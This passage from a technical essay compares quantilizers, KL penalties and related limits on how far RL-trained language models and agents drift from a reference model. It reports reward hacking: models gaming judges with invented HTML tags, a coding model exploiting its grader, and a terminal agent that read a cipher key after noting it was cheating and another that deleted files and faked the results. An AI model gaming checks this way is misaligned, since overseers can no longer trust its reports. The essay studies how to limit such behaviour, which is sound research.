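| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 38,000 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 23,000 |

With q = 0.5, a sequence of 20 actions that people would produce about once in a million tries can become certain. This happens if every step offers two equally likely actions, because the quantilizer then always takes the better one, as a maximizer would. To keep the ceiling at 10 over 1,000 steps, q would have to be about 0.998, so the agent could discard only the worst 0.2% of actions at each step.

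However, an agent needs this compounding to do well on long tasks, because a ratio bound limits successes as well as harm. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and people get each step right half the time, so they complete it about once in a million tries. A quantilizer that ranks whole runs with q = 0.1 completes it at most about ten times in a million. One that quantilizes each step with q = 0.5 could complete it every time.

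### When costs add up

Taylor also considered a weaker requirement that covers only costs that add up over separate games. Each game's expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, so the same bound holds for the total, however many games there are. An agent could then quantilize every step without losing the guarantee.

Her share-trading example shows why this assumption can be dangerous. An AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Elsewhere, a computer adds a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. The AI could choose its trades so that the file contains the source code of an unfriendly superintelligence.

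No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. If the total cost were the sum of the costs of each trade, this AI could be at most twice as harmful as random trading. But all the harm comes from the pattern of trades, which is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as by chance. Taylor did not expect an agent that quantilized each trade independently to produce such a pattern. She suspected that such agents were usually safe, and she asked for an assumption about costs that would allow these agents but still rule out the trading scheme.

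Her weaker bound also requires that one game does not affect the next. Suppose a robot can reach a chemical store only by choosing the right-hand door ten times in a row, and people choose that door half the time. People then reach the store about once in 1,024 attempts, while a robot that quantilizes each choice with q = 0.5 could reach it every time. Even if every minute in the store does the same harm, so that the total is a simple sum, the robot's expected harm would be 1,024 times that of people.

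### How KL penalties add up

KL divergence also grows with the length of a run, but by addition, because it uses the logarithm of the density ratio. The divergence of a whole run is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Changing a choice between two actions from 50–50 to 66–34 adds about 0.05 nats. A thousand such changes add about 50 nats, which is the divergence of a quantilizer that keeps only one run in 5 × 10²¹.

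How far a KL penalty limits this total depends on whether the developer sums the penalty over steps or averages it. Suppose an agent gets one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each run, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.05. The best policy must score at least as well as the reference model on reward minus penalty, and it can gain at most 1 point of reward over that model. If the penalty is β times the sum of the divergences at each step, the best policy's total divergence is at most 1/0.05 = 20 nats, however long the run is.

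If the developer instead divides the sum by the number of steps, the limit becomes 20 nats per step, or 20,000 nats for 1,000 steps. Averaging has the same effect as dividing β by the length of the run. Even under a summed penalty, the total can grow if the agent earns a separate reward at every step. The lifetime limit that Cohen and colleagues studied avoids both problems because it applies to the total divergence.

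### Choosing at random once

An agent can avoid compounding by making its random choice only once. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but in corrupt states the reward the agent observes can be wrong. They prove that if any state could be corrupt in any way, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss, so they assume a limit on how many states are corrupt.

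The simplest quantilizing agent in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, goes there and stays. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt, and true rewards are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. With the threshold that gives the best guarantee, 0.968, about 32 states qualify. The agent picks the corrupt one about 3% of the time, so its true reward averages at least about 0.94 in the long run. A maximizer would stay in the corrupt state forever if that state had the highest observed reward.

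This guarantee covers lost reward rather than harm. It also assumes that the agent can always return from any state it reaches, so it does not protect an agent that must try everything first from a mistake it cannot undo.

Everitt and colleagues also show that the outcome depends on what the agent randomizes over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that picks randomly among the actions almost always reaches the corrupt state, while one that picks randomly between the two states reaches it half the time. Sampling whole policies can fail in the same way if most high-scoring policies get their reward from a single corrupt state.

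Their general design therefore samples among policies that get reward from different states. They prove a similar bound for it, but the bound is often weak when an agent has to travel between rewarding states. They say the definition is for theoretical purposes only, because the agent would have to evaluate every fixed policy.

The simpler agent was tested on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. With four goal tiles, quantilizing agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning, a standard method for maximizing reward. With one goal tile, they averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three thresholds should select the same two tiles, so the differences probably come from how the agents learned rather than from the theory.

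### Limiting how often an agent visits each state

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, and a companion post, stayed closer to Taylor's proof. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states and actions and the probability that each action leads to each state. The hidden cost is now a penalty for being in a state, and it averages at most 1 over the states that a reference policy visits. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value, which works out as

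average reward − η · (highest visit ratio)

The visit ratio of a state is the share of time the new policy spends there divided by the share the reference policy spends there, and η sets the weight of the penalties. The visit ratio applies Taylor's density ratio to states instead of actions. In the example with the doors, the visit ratio for the chemical store shows the 1,024-fold increase that a limit on each choice misses.

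If future rewards are discounted at a fixed rate, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Kosoy also proves that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing in this setting.

The guarantee still assumes that each state has a cost and that these costs add up over time. In the share-trading example, it would cover the harm only if each state included the whole history of trades, which would require more than 2^1,000,000 states. A language-model agent has the same problem, since its next action can depend on everything in its transcript. With so many states, even an algorithm that is fast relative to their number is of little practical use.

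### A bound from correlated rewards

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also limit which states an agent visits, but they assume a correlation between rewards instead of a hidden cost. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

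One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short travel times when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximize it block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the highway and leaves the drivers behind them stuck.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

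true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average density ratio over the states and actions the new policy visits, minus 1. For a q-quantilizer over those visits, it equals 1/q − 1.

With χ² = 1, the proxy reward can improve by at most one standard deviation. If it improves by 0.8 and r is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. If r is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.13, so the policy might be worse than the base policy. The designer has to estimate r without knowing the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some environments the lower bound can never be positive.

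They also prove that penalties on divergence between action choices cannot give such a guarantee in general. Their proof uses an agent that can move from a good state to a bad one and never return. Suppose the probability of this move at each step is 1% under the base policy and 2% under a new policy. Over 100 steps, the expected share of time in the bad state is 37% under the base policy and 57% under the new one, while the new policy's divergence in the good state is only 0.004 nats per step. With probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% over 1,000 steps, the shares stay close to 37% and 57%, but the divergence per step is about a tenth as large.

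The theorem covers penalties averaged over time. In both versions of this example, the summed divergence stays near 0.17 nats, so a summed KL penalty would not vanish as the run got longer. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a language model writing text, the summed KL divergence over tokens equals the KL divergence between the states and actions visited. Their objection therefore does not apply to ordinary RLHF, but they expect the two penalties to differ as developers train agents on long conversations and tool use.

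They compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, as the median of five training runs:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on action choices | χ² on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
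| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Insulin dosing shows most clearly how small changes compound. The proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Training with a KL penalty on action choices left the policy slightly worse than the base policy, while training with a χ² penalty achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true reward.

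In RLHF, limiting answers and limiting visited states are the same thing, so the methods differ only in the type of divergence. The χ² penalty's advantage in RLHF is 0.13 points, less than the variation between runs under the KL penalty. The experiments are therefore good evidence for limiting visited states in long tasks, but weak evidence for replacing KL with χ² in RLHF. All the figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which a designer could not identify without the true reward. However, the penalties on visited states also worked over a wider range of weights.

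A penalty on the states a policy visits cannot be calculated directly, unlike a penalty on its action choices. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the states visited by the two policies, and use it to estimate the density ratio. These estimates are probably least reliable for states that the base policy almost never visits, which is where rare disasters would occur.

Good behaviour may also be unfamiliar. Suppose a safe policy earns 10 points of proxy reward at zero divergence, an ideal policy earns 12 at a divergence of 1, and a hacking policy earns 20 at a divergence of 3. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if the penalty weight is below 2, and it beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 4, so no weight makes it the best of the three. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests for this problem in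 several gridworlds, with ten training runs in each, and reports that in many cases no weight works.

### Limits in recent work on agents

Some recent work on agents limits KL divergence over whole episodes, but only as a penalty. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents, uses an objective that sums the KL penalty over every step of an episode. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) also uses a KL term towards a reference policy to train an agent that searches for information over many turns.

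Other projects average the penalty, so the total divergence can grow with length. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each run a single reward but averages the KL term over its turns and tokens. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials rather than an agent, also divides the penalty by the length of the text.

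*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closer in form to a ratio bound. It multiplies the density ratios of all tokens up to the current one and clips the product to limits that depend on length. But as in PPO, these ratios compare the policy with the one that generated the training data, not with a trusted starting point.

None of these projects caps the density ratio of a whole episode relative to a reference model, although others may. Checking actions one at a time would be a poor substitute. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that, on command-line tasks, the individual actions of an agent trained with reinforcement learning remain plausible under the base model. It compares whole runs by summing the log density ratios over all turns.

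## What training runs show about the KL penalty, and where it is still used

Most of the arguments so far concern the best or worst policy under some limit, but a training run may reach neither. To see what happens during a run, researchers have to compare the proxy reward with the true quality of the answers at many points, and asking people to rate that many answers is expensive.

### A reward model in the place of people

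Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against one of the smaller models and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold model.

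The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and on the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls more slowly after the peak and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

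Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per question, or about 6 nats of divergence. The formula still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

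In practice, the number of samples best-of-n needs limits how far it can over-optimize. If the gold score peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per question, then by the formula the whole gain would be lost at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

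Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, even when increasing n lowers the true reward. But at n = 60,000, this bound allows expected harm up to 60,000 times the base model's.

At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning had gained less and lost less than best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. They add that a very small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour a lot while adding little divergence, which is also the worry behind the theorem about heavy-tailed rewards.

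### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Nearly all of these runs had no KL penalty. In one further set, Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths and plotted the gold score against the divergence. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but the curves overlapped, so the score at any given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, changing only where on the curve a run ended.

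The proxy score, however, was higher with the penalty at the same divergence. Penalized runs therefore overstated their own quality by more.

This result fits poorly with the two theoretical readings, which both single out the exponential tilt, the policy with the most proxy reward for its divergence. Here the extra proxy reward brought no extra quality, and a run that made no use of the reference model and was stopped in time did just as well. The result is consistent with the view of Jacob Hilton, one of the three researchers, that well-tuned PPO can do without the KL term. The three report that PPO's own limit on each step seems to lead to less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, though they do not know why.

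The result supports only limited conclusions. It comes from one policy size and one reward model size, and Gao and colleagues saw signs that it depends on the training settings. An average gold score would also barely change because of a disaster that happens once in 100,000 answers.

They also used their formula to estimate the value of fresh human judgments. Suppose developers split a run into k rounds, train a new reward model before each, and cover a distance of d/k in every round. Adding up the gains gives

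k · (d/k) · (a − b · ln(d/k)) = d · (a − b · ln d) + b · d · ln k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the distance travelled, so new judgments help most when developers want to move far from the starting model. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances travelled in each round.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula fit with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

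### When the penalty helps and what it costs

Whether a KL penalty improves the final model seems to depend on how easy the reward is to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward: a learned reward model, a rule that checks the final answer to a maths problem, and another language model acting as judge. They also tested their own method, gradient regularization, which uses no reference model. It steers training towards regions where small changes to the model barely change the reward, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward.

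| Reward and model size | Before RL | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

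The reward-model rows give win rates against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Although the judge model could see the correct answers, the unregularized models learned to get higher scores from it by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented this collapse. The maths rule left much less to exploit, and with it the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and hardly changed the larger one's.

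So the KL penalty helps when the judge is easily fooled, but when a program can check the answer, it hinders training or, at best, does no harm. Gradient regularization did better than the penalty in every row, which suggests that closeness to the reference model is not the only thing that keeps a proxy reliable. The method's inventors warn that it could also favour a broad region where the reward is wrong, and there is no known bound on the harm it could allow.

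They also tried resetting the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. On a summarization task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no difference for the strongest model tested. In theory, resets should be equivalent to lowering β, as should a penalty towards the previous policy, but lowering β did not reproduce the gain. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, found something similar with a new training algorithm, which did about as well as PPO on reward minus penalty but produced answers that a language model judge consistently preferred. Two procedures can have the same optimum, or score equally well on the objective, and still produce models of different quality.

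A KL penalty can prevent most of the improvement that training was supposed to produce. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which a model learned to exploit the program that graded its work. Without regularization, it did so 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prompt tested.

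One would expect this from the formula. If the reference model gives an exploit and a clever correct solution the same low probability, making either one common increases the KL divergence by the same number of nats. Only the reward could distinguish them, and here it favoured both. The experiment's remedy also uses a KL term, but one that compares the policy with the initial model in its default persona. It suppressed the exploit even under the training prompt.

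*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that existing penalties in general can curb reward hacking, but that limits on individual tokens leave the policy too little room to improve.

It is not clear that simpler remedies work. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents with up to 14 billion parameters in simple gridworlds that score safety separately from the reward the agent observes. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the observed reward, but the hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes fell. Larger models, different prompts, a longer history and a different entropy bonus did not change this pattern.

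### Ties to a safe model during narrow fine-tuning

A KL penalty can also be useful when there is no proxy reward. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Since the model behaved acceptably before fine-tuning, penalizing divergence from that earlier version is an obvious defence.

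*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) calls the KL penalty one of the more promising defences, and cites work by Soligo and co-authors in which the penalty suppressed the wider misbehaviour. But a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. The penalty also made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differ from what they already do.

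This fragility is not surprising, because a penalty affects only the training stage that uses it, and a later stage can undo its effect. A quantilizer has an advantage here because it applies its ceiling every time it chooses an action. Some rival defences instead supply the bad trait during training, for example in the system prompt, so that there is less pressure on the model to acquire it.

### A weaker penalty under the same name

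Developers who keep the penalty may not be using the one the theory describes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It puts the KL penalty in a separate loss term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how strongly each version of the KL penalty pushes against an answer. The push is proportional to the logarithm of the answer's density ratio in the standard version, and to 1 − 1/ratio in GRPO's version.

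| Density ratio of the answer | Standard push | GRPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

A positive number pushes the answer's probability down. The versions agree while the policy is close to the reference model. Once an answer has become much more likely than under the reference model, GRPO's push levels off at 1, while the standard push keeps growing. Liu and colleagues therefore describe GRPO's term as a biased approximation that gives weak regularization late in training. When an answer has become much less likely, GRPO's term can cause sudden, excessively large updates.

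Their formula has a further consequence for rare disasters. Averaged over the policy's own answers, GRPO's push is

Σ P(a) · (1 − ref(a)/P(a)) · ∇ln P(a) = −Σ ref(a) · ∇ln P(a)

where ∇ is the rate of change as the model's parameters change. (The term Σ P(a) · ∇ln P(a) disappears because probabilities always add up to 1.) The right-hand side is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the divergence in the reverse of the usual order. It averages over what the reference model does, so it mainly discourages the policy from giving up the reference model's habits.

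The policy described earlier departs from its reference model only one time in a hundred, to give a one-in-a-billion answer. Its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats in the standard order but about 0.01 nats in the reverse order, and the reverse figure would be no higher if the answer were a thousand times rarer. GRPO applies its term token by token, and often to answers from a slightly older policy, so its penalty does not exactly match the reverse divergence. But a developer who hopes that a KL penalty will keep rare answers rare has more reason to worry about GRPO's version than about PPO's. Liu and colleagues recommend going back to the standard penalty, or using half the square of the log density ratio as the loss, which has the same gradient on average.

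### Who still uses it

Many recent models learn reasoning from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Lambert observes in *Lecture 10* that developers of such models often dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning. RLHF with learned reward models still usually includes the penalty.

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set the KL coefficient to 0 when training models to work in a computer terminal. Lambert, a member of the team, says they had tried a small penalty, which made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

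By contrast, *ZeroGUI* (2025), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, found that the penalty was necessary. Test performance fell without the penalty and at β = 0.01, probably because the agent overfitted to its training tasks. It also fell at β = 1, which constrained the agent too much.

| Recipe | Penalty towards a reference model | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | Removed | Faster improvement | *GLM-5* |
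| Tmax | Coefficient of 0 | Higher reward without it | Ivison and colleagues; Lambert |
| DAPO | Removed | Better performance | Liu and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5 and Olmo | Removed | Freedom to move further from the base model | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, and no reference model | – | Lambert |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Uses GRPO, which normally includes one | – | Liu and colleagues |
| ProRL | Kept, with regular resets of the reference | Less overfitting, long-term stability | Liu and colleagues |
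| ZeroGUI | Kept at a moderate strength | Better test performance | *ZeroGUI* |

Ackermann and colleagues list the Kimi team's 2025 work among recipes that kept the penalty for stability, which does not quite match Lambert's account. They may mean an earlier model than Lambert does, or a different penalty. Brown and colleagues describe a version of PPO with two KL terms, one towards the previous round's policy and one towards a fixed reference model, each with its own coefficient. Both are called "KL regularization", and a recipe can drop either one and keep the other.

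These recipes are all for models that anyone can download or train. OpenAI described its penalty for InstructGPT in 2022, but there seems to be no comparable public account of the penalty, if any, used to train today's leading closed models. The open reports also have gaps. *GLM-5* describes a later stage that trains general behaviour partly with learned reward models, where a penalty should matter most, but its description of that stage does not mention one.

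### What developers use instead

Training still needs to be stabilized. Ivison and colleagues write that their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. A terminal agent takes dozens of turns on a task, and the software that generates its answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains it. Lambert reports that the instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. In this setting, the dangerous drift is between the policy that generated the training data and the policy being updated, and a KL penalty toward the original model does little to limit it.

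Developers therefore limit each update. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, training ignores a token if the two programs' probabilities for it differ by more than a factor of two, and it also clips each update as PPO does. Ivison and colleagues use DPPO, which ignores a token when an estimate of the total variation distance between the two policies exceeds 0.1. The estimate groups all tokens other than the sampled one together, so it equals the difference between the two policies' probabilities for the sampled token.

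Limiting the difference in a token's probability, instead of the ratio, moves DPPO further from a ratio bound. If a token's probability goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, the density ratio is 10,000 but the difference is only about 0.01, well within the limit. DPPO uses the difference because ratios for rare tokens are noisy, but those ratios are the ones that matter for a quantilizer.

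Training a model on its own answers may also keep it somewhat close to the original model without a KL penalty. Lambert cites a study of visual navigation in which the rules changed between training and testing. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. Shenfeld and co-authors, who studied how reinforcement learning stays near the original model, found that the KL divergence from that model on the new task predicted almost all of the variation in how much a model forgot. Staying close should therefore help a model keep old skills, but reinforcement learning's tendency to do so doesn't limit how far the model can move.

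### What dropping the penalty means

Viewing the KL penalty as a training device best explains how developers have used it. They dropped it where it slowed learning, kept it where it improved test results, and replaced it with other stabilizers when the source of instability changed. None of the developers who removed it in the recipes above describe the decision as a change in how much risk to accept.

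The evidence for the Bayesian reading is mixed. A developer who removes the penalty from maths training has decided that the reference model's distribution over solutions is not worth preserving, as long as the answers are right. But *GLM-5* also describes a final stage that brings part of the prior back. The model generates answers, and training rewards each token according to the logarithm of the probability an earlier checkpoint gives it divided by the probability the model itself gives it. This is a KL penalty with no other reward and with the earlier checkpoints as reference models. The stage is meant to recover skills that successive stages of training had eroded.

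Developers who dropped the KL penalty did so for performance, but the people who introduced it had never offered it as a limit on harm, so the claim that developers gave up a safety measure is only half right. Dropping it did remove a side effect, which was to discourage behaviour that the original model would almost never produce.

Lambert's justification is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. The maths results of Ackermann and colleagues support him, but a program that checks an agent's work is often easier to fool than one that checks a number. Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, review the 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated. It classified 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, another 10.9% as giving away the answer, and only 7.7% as clean. Training on the repaired tasks raised the 9-billion-parameter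 model's score on one benchmark to 65.6%, compared with 59.8% before the repairs. Improving the reward is a reasonable substitute for restricting the policy, provided that someone finds the faults before the policy learns to exploit them.

A light check of the finished model found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory, after noting in its reasoning that this was cheating. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Ivison and colleagues did not test whether a KL penalty would have made such behaviour rarer, and leave the connection between their recipe and the hacking to future work.
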